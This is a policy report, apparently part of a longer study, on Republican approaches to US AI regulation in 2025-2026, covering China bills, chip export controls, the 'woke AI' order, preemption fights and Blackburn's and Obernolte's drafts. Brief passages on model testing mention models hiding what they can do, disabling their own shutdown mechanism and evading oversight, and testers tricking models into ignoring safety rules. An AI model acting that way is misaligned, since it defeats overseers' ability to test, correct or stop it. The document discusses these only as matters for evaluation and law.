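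The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property produced in China, and exports of American AI technology to China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China, working on it with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, or sending them research information.

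A company that broke the research ban would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Either would also lose its federal licenses, contracts and grants, and could get no federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times its losses. The bill applies the penalties in the main export-control statute to import and export violations, including up to 20 years in prison for willful ones.

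*Hawley's AI bill proposes jail for downloading Chinese AI models* concluded that anyone who knowingly downloaded DeepSeek's model could go to prison for that long. This reading is possible but uncertain, because the bill bans "importation" without defining it, and the Commerce Department or a court would have to decide whether a download counts. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the user acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was illegal. The bill's civil penalties for imports don't require willfulness, so a start-up that built its product on a Chinese open model without checking the model's origin could be fined.

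Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object to much more than the treatment of DeepSeek. They point out that the bill's definition of AI ends with a catch-all broad enough to cover all software. An American company that uses PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, might be importing Chinese AI because PyTorch contains code by engineers at Chinese organizations. Under the export ban, an American researcher who posts code publicly would be exporting it once somebody at a Chinese university downloaded it.

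Congress could fix most of this by limiting the import ban to finished models from Chinese companies and exempting published research. The research ban would still be a problem for AI safety because it makes no exception for safety work. An American university could not work with a Chinese one to develop tests for loss of control, though both countries would benefit from better tests.

Hawley had no cosponsor when he introduced the bill, and Gupta and Reddie thought it unlikely to pass without major changes. The bill is more useful as evidence that Hawley sees both Chinese AI and American technology companies as threats, so warnings about China do not make him want fewer rules at home.

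### The race argument

Most Republicans who warn about China want fewer rules. They argue that safety rules slow American developers, that China will not hold its own developers back, and that the country with the most capable AI will gain a lasting advantage. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that because AI helps to improve other AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

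Reynold Schweickhardt made a different case in a Daily Signal opinion article, *Is Congress Undermining Trump's AI Agenda?* (2026). He thinks the country whose AI other people use will win the race. He noted that Z.ai, a Chinese start-up, had released a model in June that was nearly as powerful as Anthropic's best.

Mast's and Schweickhardt's arguments count against different rules. The effect Mast describes happens mostly inside the laboratory. If federal testers held up a finished model for 60 days, its developer could still use it to help build the next one, so it would lose sales but little research time. His argument is therefore a serious objection to limits on training or internal use, such as the pause Bernie Sanders wants, but a poor one to tests before release. Schweickhardt's argument does count against delaying a release, since foreign customers might choose a Chinese model in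 the meantime, but Hawley's testing bill would not normally cause a delay.

Populists usually reply that if the American lead matters so much, the companies should stop selling China the means to catch up. Bannon's demand for a complete cutoff of American chips to China fits this reasoning. The reply works better against Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips and has lobbied to sell them to China, than against a developer such as OpenAI, whose main complaint is about rules on its own models. A cutoff also cannot guarantee the lead. Gupta and Reddie cite a DeepSeek test in which a Huawei chip reached 60 percent of the performance of a restricted Nvidia chip.

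The other reply is that many rules have nothing to do with the AI race with China. The 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws made this point. Tom Cotton, a leading China hawk, evidently agrees when it comes to children's chatbots, since he cosponsors the GUARD Act.

The race argument has a mixed record in Congress. Supporters of the moratorium relied on it and lost 99 to 1. No bill to test frontier models has reached the floor, so it is unknown how many Republicans would vote against one because of China. But House Speaker Mike Johnson used the argument to reject a pause on AI development, and he largely controls which bills the House votes on. He could stop a bill that most members would support.

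### Three bills on chips

Hawkishness toward China has also led to proposed restrictions on the industry. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China. Mast responded by introducing the AI Overwatch Act, which would give his committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review, and possibly block, licenses to export advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) compares this power to the one Congress has over arms sales.

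The White House adviser David Sacks and some of Trump's best-known online supporters opposed Mast's bill to curb chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", The Ticker's *US House boosts bill on Nvidia AI chips* reports. A year earlier she had attacked the appointment of Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan, so populist hostility to the tech right did not extend to Nvidia's exports. Mast replied that Nvidia could sell as many chips as it liked if they were only for Xbox games. His committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026. Democrats backed it after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office. A source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control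 AI Chip Shipments to China* thought the campaign against the bill had improved its odds.

Cotton's Chip Security Act would combat smuggling by requiring advanced chips to have a way to report their location and exporters to notify the government if someone diverted or tampered with them. Mast's committee approved a similar House bill 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, argued that foreign buyers would stop trusting American products if they thought the government controlled them.

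The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it with another Republican and two Democrats, including Chuck Schumer. The most advanced machines come from allied countries, chiefly the Dutch company ASML, so the United States would first ask its allies to adopt matching controls. If an ally refused, American controls would apply to its companies anyway. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf.

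### The 2026 defense bill

Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good vehicle for measures that might fail alone. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, to the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support and that it was dropped from the bill.

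Supporters tried again in July 2026 with all three bills. The Chinese government denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked the administration to have the provisions removed or weakened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). On the right, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the measures would harm the American chip industry. The major AI companies' trade groups lobbied hard against the bills, though Anthropic was an exception among those companies.

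A scandal then made Nvidia much harder to defend. Lawmakers were investigating its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and the undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. By November 24 so many Republicans had turned against Nvidia that Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* suggested a bill might pass with a veto-proof majority. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that senators from both parties would "put the screws to these people".

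On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had obeyed the export rules. The chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said, "Profit will never come before patriotism" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time that day (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed.

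The negotiated version would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in data centers abroad. Allies would have 150 days to match the controls on chipmaking machines. As a concession, the negotiated version would still let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the full defense package, so the bills were close to enactment but not yet law.

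In this case, concern about China clearly changed a bill. Nvidia had gotten a similar measure removed a year earlier, with the same ally in the White House. The scandal probably explains most of the different outcome, though Nvidia also had less to lose by then. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Scott's remark about profit could have come from Hawley, and it closely matched the complaint of the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the Republicans who led this effort were China hawks more than populists. They were restricting a company's sales to an enemy, and many of them might not vote to restrict what it builds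 at home.

Some AI safety advocates want chip controls for their own reasons. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can track software. Location reports would help the government find large clusters of chips, as a treaty limiting AI development would require. They would also help with the hardware monitoring plan that Hawley's testing bill would require. A longer American lead could give developers more time to test their models, but nothing in the three bills would require them to use it that way. A senator could vote for all three without accepting any duty on American AI developers.

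### The "woke AI" order

Conservative complaints about censorship moved from social media to chatbots after several embarrassing episodes. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. Trump cited that episode when he signed an executive order on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

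*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

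The government enforces the principles through its contracts. The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance, after which each new contract for a language model had to include the principles. If a company breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for shutting the system down. The guidance could make exceptions for national security systems.

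Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Order Against Woke AI Will Create Real Harm* objects that the administration was redefining neutrality to suit its own politics. The order names only DEI as a dogma, which supports that criticism. But the article overstates the order's reach when it says the order bars any system that "exhibits political or ideological bias". A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgments, for instance by publishing the standing instructions it gives the model, its specifications or its test results. The order does not cover private sales, and it expresses reluctance to regulate them.

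Trump did not need Congress for any of this. Complaints about "woke AI" have come closest to changing a bill in Marsha Blackburn's draft AI law, which would require audits for political bias as well as tests for dangerous models.

### Missouri's letters to four companies

Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general tried to use consumer law against chatbots. The dispute began when MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that tracks what it considers censorship, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Most put Trump last and one refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025).

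On July 9, 2025, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He argued that their chatbots' answers ignored Trump's record, including the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. He asked whether the companies had trained their chatbots to treat political views differently, and demanded all internal records on how they selected or censored inputs. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* cites the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the statute Hawley had used to investigate Google in 2017. Bailey also suggested that chatbot makers could lose the protection of Section 230, an idea similar to one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill.

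Bailey's case was weak on its facts. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* notes that the chatbots had given reasons, such as Trump's dealings with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Republicans usually accuse technology companies of censoring too much, but Bailey was in effect complaining that they had censored their chatbots too little.

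The inquiry shows a risk of enforcement by state attorneys general, which several of Hawley's bills include. An official with broad power to demand internal records can use that power to punish companies for answers he dislikes. A narrower law, such as one on hacking by AI agents, would give him less room to do so.

### The charge against Anthropic

The administration has accused Anthropic of political bias and of seeking regulation for its own gain. The company had irritated the White House by lobbying against the moratorium. In October 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear, and blamed it for much of the new state regulation. He also accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states such as California. The dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of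 Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

By then the word "woke" covered support for state laws and limits on military use, as well as slanted answers. Some of Bannon's listeners would probably agree with Anthropic about mass surveillance if they heard the policy without the company's name.

The charge of self-interest is more substantial, but like the similar objection to licensing, it is weaker against a law that covers only the largest developers. Anthropic's position on the chip bills can support either view. It declined to join the industry's campaign on an issue that matters to Republicans, but restrictions on Chinese developers also protect it from competitors. A company's motives do not determine whether its proposal would make anyone safer.

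A busy Republican senator can dismiss a safety proposal as "woke" without reading it. The party's 2024 platform had already attacked Biden's AI order as left-wing. Groups with ties to Anthropic or effective altruism are therefore a liability for any conservative sponsor, as The Dossier's attack on Humans First showed.

Hawley has some protection from the charge because he attacks the AI companies himself, and his testing bill would bind Anthropic like any other large developer. The signers of the May 2026 letter to Trump similarly attacked "unelected elites". The charge also did not end discussion inside the administration. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that by September senior officials were meeting almost daily to consider guardrails. The charge seems to affect who can propose a rule more than whether Republicans will consider one, but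 this is partly a guess because there has been no vote on a testing bill.

### Testing for slant and testing for danger

Bailey relied mainly on a single question. A test for political slant measures how a model usually answers ordinary requests, and it needs many of them because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The tester might make many pairs of opposing requests, such as a speech in favor of a tax cut and another against it, and compare the refusals and the quality of the speeches. If a model refused 12 of 100 conservative requests and 8 of 100 liberal ones, the gap could easily be due to chance. If the same percentages held over 2,000 requests on each side, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

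Even a large test needs a standard of neutrality. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for speeches about taxes, but it doesn't help with ranking presidents, because somebody has to decide which order is correct.

A test for dangerous capability measures the most a model can do when a skilled person tries to misuse it. The testers may trick it into ignoring its safety rules, give it hacking tools, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. People of any party can usually check the result, because the model either broke into the test network or did not. Rare events also matter much more in these tests than in tests for political slant. A chatbot that gave one slanted answer in 100 would hardly be worth a complaint, but if a model's attack works once in 100 independent attempts, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87 percent chance of getting in at least once.

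A capability test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since the testers may not have tried hard enough or the model may have hidden what it could do. Tests for scheming, like tests for political slant, measure what a model tends to do, but whether a model disabled its own shutdown mechanism does not depend on the tester's politics.

### One agency with both jobs

Testing a model for political slant and testing it for dangerous abilities require much of the same access, including to its standing instructions, training data and internal test results. If Congress created an office with the power to demand such material, the office's leaders could decide how to divide its time between the two.

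The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, already has work on both political content and security risks in AI. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, according to Tech Policy Press. It also asked NIST's AI center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The center's director could put most of the staff on security tests out of concern about bioweapons, or have them count unflattering answers about the president in order to please him. The director could report either to Congress as AI testing.

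Hawley's testing bill would leave the Energy Department with a similar choice. The bill's list of harms includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties", which a Republican secretary could interpret as bias against conservatives and a Democratic one as discrimination in hiring. Because the bill sets no deadline for testing, either secretary could keep asking a company for documents until the company changed its chatbot's answers. Congress could make such pressure much harder by limiting the program to a fixed list of dangerous abilities and behaviors, such as helping to build weapons or evading shutdown.

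## White House opposition to regulation and the bids for a national rule, July 2025–June 2026

Beyond their concerns about China and "woke AI," the White House and most free-market Republicans opposed AI safety bills because they thought government should regulate the technology as little as possible. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1, they tried to override those laws through the annual defense bill and then through an executive order. Marsha Blackburn responded with a bill that combined nearly every populist demand, and two House members tried to trade federal safety rules for limits on state ones. By the end of June 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals.

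### The case against regulation

Trump wrote in his December 2025 order on state AI laws that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that differing state rules are hardest on start-ups. If ten states each required a different audit costing $200,000 a year, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 40 percent of it on audits.

Opponents also object to 50 sets of rules. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California voters would then decide what people in Texas can use. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

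Many conservatives expect a regulator to serve either the largest companies or the left. Vice President Vance raised the possibility of a regulator serving the largest companies in a speech in Paris, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking that outcome. Conservatives fear the left's influence partly because a Democratic president will eventually choose the leaders of any agency that Republicans create. Trump's example of that influence was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disfavor people because of race, sex or similar traits. He argued that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

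The free-speech objection is that a state may violate the First Amendment if it controls a model's answers or forces a developer to publish statements. This objection is serious for rules on political content but weaker against a duty to report safety tests, because governments already require companies to disclose many facts about their products.

Some opponents think existing law is enough. In September 2026, U.S. Attorney General Todd Blanche said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

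These arguments are stronger against broad laws like Colorado's, which covered ordinary employers as well as developers, than against laws on frontier AI. California's frontier law, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would not have to pay to comply with them. The complaint about 50 sets of rules still applies to frontier laws, but it supports having one federal law rather than none.

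### The SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz offered the most detailed alternative. On September 10, 2025, he released a "light-touch" framework that could preempt state rules, along with a bill to loosen federal ones, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The bill would create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a product for a limited time without following certain rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah, which opened a sandbox to all industries in 2021.

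Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation. It would have to describe the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing those risks. The office would send the request to the agency responsible for the regulation, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that the agency had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could grant the waiver.

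A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a maximum of ten years. While the waiver was in effect, the agency could not punish the company for breaking the waived rule. Customers would keep their existing rights to sue, and the company would have to report any harm within 72 hours. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast-track procedure. The program would end after 12 years.

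Suppose a company wants to make weekly updates to its software for reading X-rays, but a Food and Drug Administration rule requires a review of each major change. The company could ask for a waiver and promise to have doctors check a sample of the results. If the agency were too busy to answer in time, the White House could let the plan go ahead. This would help a company held back by an outdated rule, but it would also benefit applicants whenever an agency was short of staff.

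The bill also defines risk narrowly. "Economic damage" covers only physical harm to a consumer's property, so it would not include savings a family lost because of bad AI advice. An agency could still object that the product was unfair or deceptive.

Meta and the Information Technology Industry Council praised Cruz's AI policy framework in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, suggests that Cruz may be the Senate's most influential member on AI and credits him with guiding the only major AI bill Congress has passed since ChatGPT appeared.

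The SANDBOX Act would do little for frontier developers now, because hardly any federal regulations apply specifically to frontier models. It could matter more if Congress also passed Hawley's testing bill. The act's waivers would cover regulations and guidance but not statutes, so a developer would still have to take part in the testing program. But the Energy Department would probably set many details of the tests by regulation, and the White House could waive those. Both bills are before Cruz's committee.

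### The defense bill and the December order

Cruz's bill didn't override state laws, so supporters of preemption needed another bill to carry it. In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump called for a single federal standard. Unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium, the defense bill wasn't subject to the rule against provisions unrelated to spending. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it.

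Republicans outside Washington also objected. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the plan a subsidy to Big Tech, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had organized the governors' letter against the moratorium, asked Congress to drop it. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill would not include preemption.

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so it relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force can challenge a law on the grounds that it interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The attorney general announced the task force to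 the department's staff on January 9, 2026, in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026).

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider limiting grants to states that did not pass such laws, or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the money. Cruz had used the same method in the moratorium, but the president has less freedom than Congress to attach new conditions to money that Congress has already approved.

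Two independent agencies also had assignments. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone service, would consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that overrode conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires a model to change truthful answers. Courts might reject both claims, because the agencies would be asserting a power to override state laws, which Congress had just declined to grant.

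Finally, the order directed Sacks and another White House adviser to draft a preemption law for Congress. Their proposal could not override state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or a state government's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft law, though they made the order sound milder than the moratorium. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

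### Republican governors and the courts

DeSantis replied that an executive order could not preempt state law, although Congress could. He kept promoting his AI Bill of Rights, the Florida bill on children's use of chatbots. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, another Republican, said states had to help protect children and families even as the country tried to lead in AI.

The governors' resistance helped keep preemption out of the defense bill, but DeSantis's own bill stalled in the Florida House. Some state officials supported a federal law. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for comprehensive regulation of AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

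The administration's first target in court was Colorado's 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect. The law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, regulated business in other states, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

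The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado was authorizing discrimination in the name of preventing it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes a post by Sacks saying that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

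Colorado's attorney general reportedly agreed to suspend enforcement of the state's AI anti-discrimination law (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*). The state had repealed the law by July, but the administration still used Colorado as an example in a new proposal that month against state AI laws it considered ideological (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The White House got what it wanted, but its lawsuit was only part of the reason. Proskauer notes that efforts to amend or delay the law were already under way in Colorado.

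xAI also sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This was a poor choice politically because Republican governors had cited this kind of law in their letter against the moratorium.

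The order did not stop states from regulating frontier AI. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on the largest models in May 2026, and California and New York kept their frontier laws. Even so, a legislator in a poorer state might hesitate to sponsor a bill that could cost the state federal grants, and a list of enacted laws would not show that effect.

### Blackburn's seventeen titles

On December 19, 2025, Sen. Marsha Blackburn published an outline of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which took up Trump's call for a national law but added duties that the White House had not requested. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by her office, she praised the president for seeking federal standards "instead of pushing AI amnesty". Steve Bannon had used the phrase "AI amnesty" against her compromise with Cruz six months earlier.

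A full draft of the Senate bill followed in March 2026. Its acronym comes from its formal name, which begins *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. Many of its 17 titles reuse other senators' bills.

| Title | Main provision |
|---|---|
| I | Chatbot developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users |
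| II | Public companies and federal agencies must report every quarter how AI has affected their hiring and layoffs |
| III | Repeals Section 230 |
| IV | Sets a duty of care toward minors online and lets users see content without manipulation |
| V | Bans AI companions for minors, as in the GUARD Act |
| VI | Creates a mandatory testing program for advanced AI, as in Hawley's S. 2938 |
| VII | Makes developers liable for harm, as in the AI LEAD Act |
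| VIII | Requires yearly audits for political bias |
| IX | Gives the federal AI standards center a basis in statute and sets up voluntary testing |
| X | Creates a national AI research resource |
| XI | Protects electricity customers from the cost of data centers |
| XII | Gives people rights over AI copies of their voice and appearance |
| XIII | Allows subpoenas for records about AI models |
| XIV | Sets rules for information that shows where digital content came from |
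| XV | Ends the fair-use defense for unauthorized AI training on copyrighted works |
| XVI | Lets federal agencies buy only "unbiased" language models |
| XVII | Contains the clause on preemption and other general provisions |

Title VI of Blackburn's draft would make participation in testing mandatory, while Title IX would have the standards center and the Energy Department run voluntary tests and would give the center no new enforcement power. Congress could reasonably have both, with the voluntary program developing methods for later use in the mandatory one. But companies would have more reason to cooperate with whichever program had lighter requirements, and the draft would be clearer if it explained how the two would work together.

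Section 801 would require every provider of a "high-risk" AI system to hire an independent auditor each year to look for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation. The auditor would get access to all relevant information and systems, and the provider would report the results to the Federal Trade Commission within 180 days. Although Title VIII is headed "Bias Mitigation and Equity", section 801 does not mention discrimination by race or sex.

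A system is high-risk if its use creates a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. Examples include uses in education, employment and law enforcement, and the commission would decide which systems qualify. Software that screens job applicants would probably need an audit. A general chatbot that ranks presidents might not, even though conservatives' original complaint was about chatbots' answers. The section requires providers to find and report bias but does not expressly require them to correct it. A separate part would require large AI companies to give their staff yearly ethics training from a curriculum written by the commission, which seems at odds with conservative worries about federal agencies imposing values.

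Section 1701 of the bill is headed "Preemption", but it provides that nothing in the bill "shall preempt any generally applicable law", including the common law and the rules for particular industries. This wording does not support Latham & Watkins and Barnes & Thornburg, which both described the draft as preempting state law. The bill's name also includes a promise to eliminate "interstate chaos".

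So a state could still apply its ordinary negligence law to an AI company. A state law aimed specifically at AI developers is arguably not "generally applicable", so section 1701 might not protect it, but the section does not override it either. A court would probably ask whether the state law conflicted with some other part of the bill. Title VII expressly uses that test, overriding state liability law only where the two conflict.

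This matters for the vote because the White House and the industry wanted preemption most. The White House's national framework, published on March 20, two days after Blackburn's draft, called for broad preemption and light regulation by existing agencies. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* notes that Blackburn's draft ran counter to Trump's order. Her bill used the president's name and his phrase about one rulebook, but it would have given companies many new federal duties and kept most of their state ones in place.

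### Who would vote for the whole bill

Hawley would get more from the draft than almost anyone else. It includes his testing program, his liability rules, his ban on AI companions, the full repeal of Section 230 and the reports on job losses he requested in his 2025 speech. Songwriters and other artists would gain rights over their voices and a strong claim against companies that trained on their work. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists support from conservative leaders, creative groups, children's advocates and people interested in responsible AI.

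Titles VI and VII include bills from Democrats such as Richard Blumenthal and Dick Durbin. But to vote for those bills, they would also have to accept audits only for political bias and a purchasing rule modeled on Trump's "woke AI" order. Ron Wyden, who helped write Section 230, would have a strong reason to vote no.

Free-market Republicans would lose the most. Cruz had blocked a much smaller change to Section 230 in 2023. He would now have to accept the repeal of Section 230 for every website, along with new liability and mandatory tests, without getting preemption in return. Title XV would also make unauthorized copying for AI training illegal in most cases, which could threaten how the leading companies built their models. Some on the populist right had the opposite complaint. Writing in *The New American*, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that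 Blackburn called state regulation "chaos" but federal regulation "unifying".

Combining proposals can win votes when each member cares strongly about one part and only mildly dislikes the rest, but it fails when members have firm objections. A bill made of popular parts can then be unpopular as a whole. If six disputed titles each had 70 supporters in the Senate, and support for one were unrelated to support for another, only about 12 senators would support all six. This calculation is only an illustration, because real senators trade votes and follow their parties.

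The disadvantage for AI safety is that the testing program would depend on the outcome of disputes about copyright, pornography, electricity prices and political bias. A senator could oppose Title XV while agreeing completely with Blackburn's draft about dangerous models. Sixty senators seem unlikely to vote for all 17 titles, but the draft is useful as a list of what the populist coalition wants, and sponsors could take single titles from it for a must-pass bill.

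### The House draft of June 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried a simpler exchange, in which the industry would accept federal rules for frontier developers in return for limits on state law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts finally agreed. She said that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had persuaded her to act.

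On June 4, 2026, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The House draft would have made the main duties compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

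Each of these developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan had to cover models used only inside the company, including the danger that one might evade oversight. Twice a year, a private auditor with a federal license would check whether the company was following the rules and whether its plan was good enough. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

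In return, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people used and deployed AI. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* adds that the draft preserved generally applicable laws and common-law claims. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on training-data summaries and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

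The line between development and deployment could also be hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids a company to release a model until it has tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The state could call this a rule about release, but the developer could argue that it regulates how companies build and test models. Courts might need much of the three years to settle the question.

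### Resistance from both parties

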